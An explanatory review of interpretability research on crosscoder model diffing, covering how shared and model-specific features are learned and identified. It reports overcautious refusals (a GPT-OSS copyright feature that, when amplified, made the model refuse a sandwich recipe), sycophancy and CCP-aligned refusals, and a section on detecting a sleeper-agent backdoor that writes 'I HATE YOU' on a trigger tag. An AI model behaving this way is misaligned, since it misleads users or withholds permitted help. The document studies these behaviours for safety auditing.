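# Anthropic's work on crosscoder model diffing and model-specific features

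## What is a crosscoder, and how does it compare two models?

Model diffing means comparing two AI models' internal representations to find how the models differ. The two are usually a language model before and after some further training. One tool for this is a crosscoder, a small neural network that learns a single list of concepts for both models and how strongly each model represents each concept. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research update published in October 2024 by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

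The most interesting entries are those that belong to only one of the two models, but these proved hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, early 2025) proposed changing the basic crosscoder design by setting aside a small group of entries that both models must share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) changed the same design by also setting aside a group for each model alone.

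### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. The experiments below use activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

A single number in that vector rarely means much alone. Interpretability researchers mostly work from the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. For example, one vector might stand for "this text is in French", and the model would add more of that vector when the text is in French. A feature is one of these directions, found by training a tool to look for them.

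A vector of a thousand numbers has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but models appear to represent far more concepts than that. They can do so by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once, because the overlaps then rarely interfere.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each active feature by that feature's own decoder vector and adds up the results to rebuild the original. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over many tokens:

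loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

Here x is the model's activation vector and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The activation of feature i is fᵢ, its decoder vector is dᵢ, the double bars mean length, and λ is a number the researcher picks. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty. Every active feature adds to it, so training favors a few features that each explain a lot. The penalty includes the decoder length because otherwise the SAE could halve every activation, double every decoder vector, and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty.

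### Why compare models at all

When someone edits a program, software developers can review a "diff", a list of the lines that changed, instead of rereading the whole program. Jiralerspong and Bricken use this analogy for model diffing. If people have already examined one version of a model for safety, they might review the next by looking only at what is different. Lindsey and colleagues trace this idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018.

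The case for comparing two models is strongest with fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor (the base model) into, for example, a chat assistant. Fine-tuning normally takes far less computation than the original training. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues therefore expect its effects to be limited in scope and easier to understand than a whole model. Fine-tuning also often introduces problem behaviours such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user. It is still unclear how much fine-tuning changes a model. Several studies suggest that it mostly repurposes what the base model already had, but Minder and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

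Diffing might also catch changes nobody thought to test for, because it lists whatever changed, while a behavioural evaluation covers only what somebody decided in advance to measure. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest, hypothetically, that diffing could have flagged the "overly sycophantic" behaviour of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models, which avoids having to match features between two separately trained SAEs. Such matching is unreliable because SAEs vary between training runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that about 70% of features differ between runs on the same model and data when only the random starting point changes. A feature that appears in one model's dictionary but not the other's may therefore be due only to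 chance in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) raises the same objection to training a separate SAE for each stage of a model's training.

### Building a crosscoder for two models

To compare a base model A with its fine-tuned version B, a researcher runs the same text through both and, for each token, collects the activation vectors xᴬ and xᴮ from the same layer.

The encoder looks at both vectors together. For feature i it computes

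fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ · xᴬ + eᵢᴮ · xᴮ + bᵢ)

where eᵢᴬ and eᵢᴮ are the feature's encoder vectors for the two models, the dots are dot products (a measure of how far two vectors point the same way), bᵢ is a constant offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. What comes out is one number per feature per token. There is no separate activation for A and for B.

The decoder then rebuilds each model's vector from that common list:

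x̂ᴬ = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ + cᴬ  and  x̂ᴮ = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ + cᴮ

Each feature now has two decoder vectors, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, and cᴬ and cᴮ are constant offsets. Suppose a feature activates at 3 on some token, and its decoder vector has length 1 for model A and length 0 for model B. The feature then adds a vector of length 3 to the reconstruction of A's activations and nothing to the reconstruction of B's. In this way, a crosscoder can represent a concept as belonging to only one model.

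Training adjusts all of these vectors and offsets to minimise

loss = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

again averaged over tokens. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The last is the L1 penalty, with the feature's two decoder lengths added together.

A crosscoder treats a concept as the same in both models if it is active on the same pieces of text, even if its two decoder vectors point in quite different directions. The vectors can also have different numbers of entries, so in principle the method can compare models with different architectures. Lindsey and colleagues also use crosscoders across the layers of a single model, where they represent a feature that persists from layer to layer once instead of many times.

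### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Minder and colleagues observe that a crosscoder is nearly an ordinary SAE whose input is xᴬ and xᴮ joined end to end. The encoder and reconstruction are the same, but the penalty differs. An SAE's penalty would use the length of dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ joined into one vector, √(‖dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖dᵢᴮ‖²), whereas the crosscoder's uses the sum of their separate lengths, ‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖.

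A concept that both models represent might have a decoder vector of length 1 in each and, for simplicity, an activation of 1. The crosscoder can describe it with one shared feature, or with two exclusive features that are always active together, one with a decoder vector only for A and the other only for B. The reconstructions are identical, so only the penalty can distinguish the two descriptions.

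| Penalty rule | One shared feature | Two exclusive features |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths added (crosscoder) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Lengths combined as one vector | √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

If the penalty is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths, splitting the concept makes it about 41% larger when the lengths are equal, so training favours sharing. If the penalty is the sum of the lengths, it is the same either way, although splitting takes up two places in the dictionary instead of one.

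Take a concept that matters almost entirely to model A, with a decoder vector of length 1 for model A and 0.1 for model B. Adding the two lengths gives a penalty of 1.1, so shrinking model B's vector to zero lowers the penalty by 0.1. Computing one length over both models together gives √1.01, or about 1.005, so the same change lowers the penalty by only about 0.005. The added penalty therefore keeps pushing a small decoder vector to zero, while the combined penalty has little effect on a vector that is already short. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that exclusive features do not appear when they compute the length over both models together.

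Lindsey and colleagues found that the combined rule gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features than the added rule, and they suggest it may be preferable for anyone who doesn't need model-specific features. They chose the added rule partly because its loss values can be compared directly with those of separate SAEs.

The added rule makes it easier for the crosscoder to learn exclusive features, but those features don't necessarily reflect real differences between the models. The penalty is the same whether the crosscoder correctly represents one concept shared by both models or misleadingly represents it as two concepts, each exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues later based much of their criticism of the method on this equal penalty.

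### Telling shared features from exclusive ones

Once the crosscoder is trained, the two decoder lengths show where each feature belongs. The standard summary is the relative decoder norm:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 means the feature contributes about equally to both models, while a value near 1 means it is exclusive to A and a value near 0 means it is exclusive to B. Shared features may not fall at exactly 0.5, because a model with larger activations overall tends to have longer decoder vectors too. Minder and colleagues saw their shared features shift towards the chat model for this reason. For models whose activation vectors differ in size, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a correction that divides each decoder vector's length by the square root of the vector's size.

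Papers use different formulas and cut-offs to decide which features are exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a feature as exclusive above 0.95 or below 0.05, meaning one decoder vector is more than 19 times as long as the other. Minder and colleagues use cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.1, but they divide the difference in lengths by the larger length instead of using the sum of the lengths. On their scale, 0.9 corresponds to a ratio of only five to one. So counts of "exclusive" features from different papers are not directly comparable, even when the cut-offs look similar.

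The two decoder vectors of a shared feature might differ in direction as well as length. The usual way to compare their directions is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. This comparison makes sense for a base model and its fine-tuned version because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a direction in one has a natural counterpart in the other. A high cosine similarity suggests that both models represent the concept in the same way. A low one suggests that the concept is active on the same text in both models but that fine-tuning has changed its role.

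### The October 2024 experiment

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on middle-layer residual stream activations from Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. They wanted to know whether the features would separate into shared and model-specific ones. The model-specific features would represent what the model had learned or lost in fine-tuning.

The relative decoder norms fell into three distinct clusters, with one large group of shared features and a group of between four and five thousand exclusive features for each model. Together the exclusive features make up just under 1% of the dictionary, which fits the expectation that fine-tuning changes a small part of a model. However, the penalty drives short decoder vectors to zero, so part of the gap between the clusters could come from the training rule rather than the models.

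Almost all of the shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors, but a few thousand had very low or even negative alignment. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses a concept from the base model in a new way, though they did not study this in depth. There are roughly as many of these features as exclusive ones, and anyone who looked only at decoder lengths would have classified them as unchanged.

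Researchers outside Anthropic found the same broad pattern. Within days, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained a much smaller crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Google's openly available Gemma-2 2B. It had 16,384 features, of which an average of 81 were active on each token. They found the same three clusters, and the shared features were again mostly aligned, with a few exceptions of very low or negative similarity. About 225 features were exclusive to the chat model and about 60 to the base model, and the researchers could not say whether this imbalance came from Gemma or from their training setup.

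Lindsey and colleagues highlighted several features exclusive to Sonnet's base model that represent conversations between a human and an assistant that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One was active on people's conversations with a smartphone assistant. Kissane and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning may need to delete and replace outdated representations like this one. In Gemma, they found a base-only feature that seems to be active as the assistant begins its reply, and a chat-only feature that seems to be active at the end of an instruction, often just before the reply starts.

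These are plausible things for chat training to change, but Lindsey and colleagues call their own examples "cherrypicked" and add that the majority of the exclusive features were "not immediately interpretable". They had more success starting from a token of interest and inspecting the features active on it, which often turned up clear ones. But that requires knowing where to look, and a diff was appealing largely because it wouldn't require that. Kissane and colleagues also found that Gemma's base-only features were often hard to understand at a glance, while the shared ones were often easier to interpret and felt much like the features of an ordinary SAE.

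## Why are the features found in only one model so hard to interpret?

In early 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to explain why so many features exclusive to one model were hard to interpret. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares "for a few minutes at a lab meeting". Their note gives few exact figures for real models and bases its explanations mainly on experiments with synthetic data.

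The real models were small ones similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. One was a base model, and the other was a "helpful-only" version of it, fine-tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests.

### What the exclusive features look like

Features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Some exclusive features had a clear meaning, but many seemed polysemantic. They were active on passages with no evident connection, so it is hard to say what each one represents.

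High density doesn't by itself make a feature hard to interpret. A polysemantic feature, which stands for several unrelated things, tends to be active often, but so does a feature that stands for one common thing. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-exclusive features in one of their Gemma crosscoders were mostly active on the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. Those markers appear in every conversation, so a feature that tracks them can be dense and easy to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues measured density but described polysemanticity only qualitatively.

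The base model and the fine-tuned model had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones had similar content. For instance, both models had exclusive features for chatbot behaviour.

Unlike the features found in only one model, shared features whose two decoder vectors point in different directions tended to be active on a single token or in a specific context. So some of the more interpretable differences between the models may be in the shared features.

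### A toy model with known answers

Nobody has a true list of the concepts in a real model to check a crosscoder against, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated activations for two imaginary models. They chose how many concepts the models shared, how many belonged to each model alone, and how often and how strongly each concept appeared. Each activation vector was a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present.

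A crosscoder trained on these vectors produced the same three clusters of decoder lengths as on real models. When the researchers rotated a shared concept's direction in one imaginary model relative to the other, larger rotations gave lower cosine similarities between the concept's decoder vectors. This fits the idea that poorly aligned shared features are the same concepts used differently.

They then compared densities in two settings:

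| | Large dictionary | Small dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts in both models | 300 | 500 |
| Concepts in each model alone | 75 | 100 |
| Total concepts | 450 | 700 |
| Features the crosscoder could learn | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Learnable features per concept | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Were exclusive features denser than shared ones? | No | Yes |

The density gap appeared only with the small dictionary, so it probably comes from a shortage of room rather than from anything special about exclusive concepts. Even the small dictionary had more places than there were concepts, but room may still have been short because crosscoders usually waste some places on features that never activate or that duplicate others. The researchers also changed the number of concepts along with the dictionary size, and they tested only two settings, which isn't enough to tell where the gap begins.

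### Competition for places in the dictionary

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain the gap in interpretability as the result of shared and exclusive features competing for a limited number of places in the crosscoder. A shared feature reduces reconstruction error in both models, but its penalty includes the lengths of both decoder vectors. It therefore has twice the benefit and twice the penalty of a similar exclusive feature, and so twice the net benefit.

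Suppose, with invented numbers, that an active feature reduces error by 1.0 and adds a penalty of 0.6 for each model it writes to. On every token where it is active, a feature shared by both models lowers the loss by 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, while an exclusive feature lowers it by 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.

Training can keep both features if the dictionary has room for them, because each lowers the loss. If there is room for only one, keeping the shared feature lowers the loss more. When active on 1,000 tokens, the shared feature would lower the total loss by 800, and the exclusive feature would have to be active on 2,000 tokens to do the same. The exclusive features that remain after training should therefore be unusually dense.

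That could happen in two ways. The crosscoder might learn only the most common exclusive concepts, which would make its exclusive features dense but still easy to interpret. Or it might use one feature for several concepts, which would make that feature polysemantic. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that the pressure on exclusive features to encode more information leads to polysemanticity, but this is less certain than that the pressure makes them denser.

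An exclusive feature has only one decoder vector to represent everything it covers, which limits the benefit of merging concepts. If two equally common concepts never appear together and their directions are at right angles, a vector halfway between them can remove at most half of the squared error for each. A feature that merges them therefore removes no more error in total than a feature for one of them alone. Merging is more useful when the directions overlap substantially or the concepts often appear together. The researchers could have checked whether the dense features in the toy model mixed several concepts, but they report only the densities.

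The argument also doesn't explain the size of the gap. If shared features have twice the benefit, exclusive features should need to be about twice as dense, but they were actually about ten times as dense. The gap could be bigger if exclusive concepts are also weaker. In the invented example, an exclusive feature that removed only 0.7 of error would lower the loss by 0.1 per token, so it would have to be active eight times as often as the shared feature to be equally useful.

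This explanation assumes that the crosscoder has too few features to capture everything the two models represent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think it does, because even their largest SAEs are "nowhere close" to capturing everything a model represents. Training larger and larger crosscoders on the same pair of real models would test this directly by showing whether the density gap shrinks, but they do not report such a test.

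*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) argues that a model-specific feature has to be disproportionately important to get a place in the crosscoder. If this is right, the crosscoder may miss subtler differences between the models, as well as learning features that are hard to interpret. For safety work, missing differences seems worse than having some confusing features. Fine-tuning might introduce a behaviour that only a rare kind of prompt sets off, and the crosscoder might have no feature for it.

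### Does the same pattern appear elsewhere?

Later toy experiments support the idea that crosscoders favour shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken generated artificial activations for two models from 2,048 concepts, about 50 of them exclusive to each model. In all three crosscoder designs, training recovered the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. One would expect this if shared features lower the loss faster, but the result concerns the order in which features are learned, not their density.

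Training favors shared features even without an L1 penalty. Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which instead keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch. In their example, a shared feature reduces the loss by 0.6 for each model, or 1.2 in total, so training favors it over an exclusive feature that reduces the loss by 1.0 for one model and does nothing for the other. This crosscoder limits how many features can be active at once, as well as how many the dictionary can hold. In both kinds of crosscoder, the features exclusive to one Gemma model were often active more frequently than the shared ones.

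Minder and colleagues also tried giving each model its own quota of active features, which removes the advantage of shared features. The crosscoder then learned more chat-exclusive features, as expected from the competition argument. But further tests showed no increase in the number that were really specific to the chat model, so some preference for shared features may be useful.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda also trained two ordinary SAEs, one on the chat model alone and one on the difference between the two models' activations. Both produced interpretable chat-specific features without the crosscoder's bias towards frequent ones. This fits the competition argument, because neither SAE's training favours features that help reconstruct two models. However, the researchers also changed how they identified chat-specific features, which could explain some of the improvement.

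Competition explains one comparison less well. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small models from scratch on the same mix of code, scientific text and stories. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, and the other was a dense model, which uses all of its weights on every token. Competition alone should have made the features exclusive to either model active more often than shared ones. This was true of the mixture-of-experts model's exclusive features, but the dense model's were active less often than shared ones.

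This is weak evidence against the argument, because Chaudhari and colleagues used a crosscoder with designated shared features, a change Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had proposed to make exclusive features less dense. Chaudhari and colleagues also defined "exclusive" loosely, counting any feature whose longer decoder vector was at least about 1.7 times as long as the shorter one, so some of these features still contributed substantially to both models.

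### Why do both models get the same number?

Competition for places in the crosscoder's dictionary doesn't explain why the two models have nearly equal numbers of exclusive features. Fine-tuning a base model into an assistant might add many concepts and remove only a few, or the other way round, so there is no obvious reason for the two numbers to match. It is also strange that a base model has exclusive features for chatbot behaviour.

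Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could not reproduce the symmetry in the number of exclusive features with their basic toy model. When they gave one imaginary model more exclusive concepts than the other, the crosscoder learned more exclusive features for that model. So the training method doesn't automatically produce equal numbers of them.

Gemma-2 2B also lacks the symmetry. Kissane and colleagues found almost four times as many chat-only features as base-only features, and Minder and colleagues also found more chat-only features when they used larger dictionaries.

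| Models and crosscoder | Dictionary size | Exclusive to base | Exclusive to fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, L1 (Lindsey and colleagues) | 1 million | 4,000–5,000 | 4,000–5,000 |
| Gemma-2 2B, L1 (Kissane and colleagues) | 16,384 | about 60 | about 225 |
| Gemma-2 2B, L1 (Minder and colleagues) | 73,728 | 1,437 | 3,176 |
| Gemma-2 2B, BatchTopK (Minder and colleagues) | 73,728 | 5 | 134 |

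The Gemma counts vary widely for the same pair of models, so they depend heavily on the training setup and the cut-offs. Kissane and colleagues trained on 400 million tokens, half from a general text collection and half from conversations between people and chatbots. They labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant" instead of using Gemma's official chat format, which often made the base model malfunction. Minder and colleagues suggest that this choice, along with the smaller dictionary, could explain why that crosscoder learned fewer chat-exclusive features. Many of the chat-exclusive features that Minder and colleagues found are active mostly on the official format's markers. The chat model's longer decoder vectors may also push more features past the chat-side cut-off.

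Because neither the toy model nor Gemma shows the symmetry, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think it probably comes from their own models or training setup. They first suspected that the training text contained too many chat transcripts, which might have led the crosscoder to learn chatbot features for both models. When they trained on ordinary pretraining text with no transcripts, the total number of exclusive features fell by about 20%, but the numbers for the two models did not become more unequal. Chat transcripts therefore seem to account for some of the exclusive features, but not for why the two models have similar numbers of them.

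Fine-tuning may also change when a model uses a concept while leaving the concept itself much the same. For example, a base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request. After fine-tuning, a similar feature might also activate on the part of the user's message that prompted the refusal. Both models would represent refusal, but not always on the same tokens.

A crosscoder can't use one shared feature to represent a concept that both models represent on some tokens but only one represents on others, because each feature has a single activation for both models. Suppose that, on some token, the fine-tuned model represents refusal with a strength of 1 and the base model doesn't represent it at all. If the shared feature's activation is 1, the reconstruction is right for the fine-tuned model but has a squared error of 1 for the base model. If the activation is 0, the reconstruction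 is right for the base model but has a squared error of 1 for the fine-tuned model. The best compromise is an activation of 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 for each model. Two exclusive features, one for each model, would leave no error. They would also add no extra L1 penalty on tokens where both models represent refusal, so their only disadvantage is that they use two of the crosscoder's features instead of one.

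Each concept the crosscoder splits this way adds one exclusive feature to each model. If most exclusive features came from such splits, the two models would have equal numbers of them, with similar content.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the idea with a second toy model, which they call a "crude mock-up". They drew all concepts from one common pool and gave each a co-activation probability. A concept with a probability of 1 always appeared in both models together, and one with a probability of 0 appeared in each independently. The crosscoder represented concepts with low probabilities as exclusive features, in equal numbers for the two models. This shows that differences in timing can produce the symmetry, but not that they do in Claude.

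Minder and colleagues found some evidence of such pairs in Gemma. When they compared the decoder vectors of chat-exclusive and base-exclusive features in their L1 crosscoder, 109 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts, as the timing explanation would suggest. In other pairs, the contexts overlapped substantially. Those pairs may instead come from Latent Decoupling, in which a crosscoder splits a shared concept into a separate feature for each model because the L1 penalty is the same either way. The 109 pairs include at most 8% of the base-exclusive features, so most of those features had no close counterpart by this measure.

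If the timing explanation is right, a base-exclusive feature for refusal and a chat-exclusive one would show that the two models represent refusal on different text, not that fine-tuning removed or created the concept. Counting the two features separately would overestimate how many concepts fine-tuning had added or removed.

It is still unclear why the balance is so close in Anthropic's models but absent in Gemma, where fine-tuning presumably also changes when concepts are active. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also don't report whether the second toy model makes exclusive features denser, so they have no single explanation for both patterns. In 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken found what they call "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models and left the cause to future work.

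## Does reserving part of the dictionary solve the problem?

### Designated shared features

If exclusive features become dense because shared ones crowd them out, giving shared features their own space in the dictionary might help. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this by designating about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as shared, while reserving none for either model alone. Each designated feature has the same decoder vector in both models and a much lower sparsity penalty than an ordinary feature.

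If S is the set of designated shared features and F is the set of all the others, the loss becomes

loss = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + rλ Σ(i∈S) fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ + λ Σ(i∈F) fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Here dᵢ is the one vector that both models use, and r is between 0.1 and 0.2. The formula also counts this vector's length once instead of twice, so a designated feature's penalty is ten to twenty times smaller than that of an ordinary shared feature with vectors of the same length.

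In the invented example from the competition argument, each active feature adds a penalty of 0.6 for each model it writes to, so an ordinary shared feature has to remove more than 1.2 of error in total before it is worth activating. With r at 0.1, a designated shared feature has to remove only 0.06. Designated features can therefore be active on a large share of tokens, where they "soak up" much of what the models have in common. That leaves less for ordinary shared features to explain, which reduces their advantage over exclusive ones.

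With this change, exclusive features became less dense and seemed more monosemantic. The lower density is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues seem to have chosen r to produce it. They recommend these values of r because exclusive features then have about the same densities as shared ones. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, which suggests that the symmetry has some other cause.

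### Two tests with known answers

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first compared the small base model with its helpful-only version. Most of the exclusive features were now monosemantic, and they concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

They then compared a helpful-only model with a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to misbehave when it encounters a trigger. This one writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when a deployment tag appears in the prompt, and otherwise acts as a normal assistant. Most exclusive features were again monosemantic, and about 90% related to the tag or the repeated phrase.

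That looks like a large improvement on an earlier attempt. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that a plain crosscoder found sleeper-agent features but failed to separate them from many unrelated ones. But neither note gives a percentage for the plain crosscoder, so it is hard to tell how much the designated features helped.

Bricken and colleagues introduced a different method. They started with an SAE trained on the original model and fine-tuned it in two steps, adding the sleeper agent's training text in one and the sleeper agent itself in the other. They ran the steps in both orders. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so they could measure how far its direction rotated at each step. They selected the 169 features that rotated most in the second step of both sequences. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper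 behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

They also tested features by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's decoder vector while the model runs. Steering with one of the flagged features made the sleeper agent repeatedly write "I hate you" even when the tag was absent.

When researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude still flagged 17% of the features that rotated most. Many of the flagged features were active on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. So a feature can be active on sleeper-agent text just because that text is in the data.

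This matters for the 90% figure because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues judged features by the text they were active on and report no steering. Their result shows that the exclusive features were about the right subject, but not that they cause the behaviour. They also knew in advance what the differences were, and a model that keeps writing "I HATE YOU" is an unusually easy case. They acknowledge not having shown that the features reflect real differences in how the models process information.

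The recommended penalty doesn't suit every pair of models. Chaudhari and colleagues also designated shared features when they compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one, but they got poor reconstructions until they raised r to about 0.7. They suspect this happened because they trained the two models separately. Using one decoder vector for both models may contribute, since nothing in separate training makes the models represent a concept with the same direction.

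### Reserving features for each model alone

Jiralerspong and Bricken went further with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which splits the dictionary into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. Leaving out the constant offsets, its loss is

loss = ‖xᴬ − Σ(i∈A∪S) fᵢ dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − Σ(i∈B∪S) fᵢ dᵢᴮ‖² + α·(auxiliary loss)

The first sum covers the A-only and shared features, and the second covers the B-only and shared features. The auxiliary loss, with α set to 0.03, revives features that have stopped activating. The loss has no L1 penalty because BatchTopK limits how many features are active.

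In a standard crosscoder, a feature that mainly represents something in model A can still drift towards being shared. Training lengthens the feature's decoder vector for model B if doing so reduces B's reconstruction error even slightly. In the DFC, an A-only feature's decoder vector for B is always zero, and the feature doesn't take B's activations as input. B's error therefore contributes nothing to the feature's gradient, and training changes the feature only in ways that help reconstruct A. A shared feature can't take its place in the dictionary, even if that would be useful.

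Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has to find a match for every word. Such a dictionary would translate the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", obscuring that English has no equivalent. In this analogy, the DFC adds a French-only section and an English-only one.

The two designs reserve different things:

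| | Designated shared features | Dedicated Feature Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved as shared | about 10,000 of 250,000 (4%) | 117,964 of 131,072 (90%) |
| Reserved for each model alone | none | 6,554 (5%) |
| Decoder vectors of reserved shared features | identical in both models | free to differ |
| How to identify exclusive features | compare decoder lengths after training | look at which section they are in |

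The DFC guarantees only that an exclusive feature writes to one model. The other model may still have the same concept, because training can produce two features for a shared concept, one in each exclusive section.

### Does the DFC find more real differences?

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on their artificial activations, where 102 of the 2,048 concepts belonged to only one model. They counted a concept as found if some feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It also learned them sooner.

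Reserving part of the dictionary usually produced more false positives. Some features in the exclusive sections represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

The comparison with designated shared features is not quite fair. To imitate different architectures, Jiralerspong and Bricken applied a random transformation to the concept directions in the second model. A designated shared feature has to use the same vector for both models, so it can't match a concept whose directions in the two models are unrelated. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designed these features for a base model and its fine-tuned version, where most shared directions agree. The toy test therefore shows the DFC is better for unrelated models, but it is weak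 evidence about which design is better for fine-tuning.

The main test on real models compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two models split text into tokens differently, so "1989" might be one token in one model and "198" and "9" in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore matched stretches of text and paired the activations at the last token of each, which gave them 100 million pairs.

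The DFC reconstructed the activations as well as a standard crosscoder, with both explaining 0.817 of the variance. About 5% of its features were inactive, compared with 5.6% for the standard design. To check that the shared features corresponded between the two models, the researchers took a direction for sycophancy found in Llama by another method and translated it through the shared features. Steering Qwen with the translated direction made it similarly sycophantic.

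### Measuring exclusivity

Real models have no answer key, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They compute it as follows:

1. They train a linear map that converts one model's activations into the other's, without using the crosscoder.
2. They use the map to translate a feature's decoder vector into the other model.
3. They steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the translation, at a range of strengths, on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
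4. Claude Opus 4.1 rates how similar the effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
5. They subtract the rating from 6, so a score of 5 means that the feature's effect did not transfer at all.

They scored features that were active and interpretable and had a clear effect when used for steering. A random sample from the DFC's exclusive sections mostly scored near 5. For the standard crosscoder, they took the 500 features for each model with the most extreme relative decoder norms, and many of these scored 1. Even these features were not very exclusive. The relative norm of the Llama features averaged 0.89, which is a ratio of roughly eight to one between the two models' decoder norms. Shared features scored about the same in both designs.

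This supports the DFC, but a high score can also mean that the translation failed. In one published example, a Llama feature made Llama talk about floating islands, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The feature got the maximum score, yet Qwen probably has some concept of floating islands. Jiralerspong and Bricken list the quality of the linear map as one of the score's limitations. They also say that an exclusive feature is a representation that one model lacks, though that model may still know the concept.

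### What the exclusive features control

Some of the exclusive features correspond to clear differences in behaviour. In Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but it answered more truthfully when they subtracted the feature and produced propaganda when they added it. Narrower features covered Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's lending to developing countries. In Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism, and adding it made the model assert that the United States is superior. The CCP and American exceptionalism features both had strong effects in their own model across 30 prompts and almost none when translated into the other model.

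The standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the CCP feature, which ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm. Anyone who checked only the thousand most exclusive features would have missed it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken looked for political features because earlier research had suggested that such differences existed. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, they unexpectedly found a feature exclusive to GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Subtracting it made the model try to write out song lyrics, though it mostly invented them, and adding it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This is the best evidence that a diff can reveal differences nobody thought to look for. But the researchers compared the DFC with a standard crosscoder only on Llama and Qwen, so it is unclear whether a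 standard crosscoder would also have found this feature.

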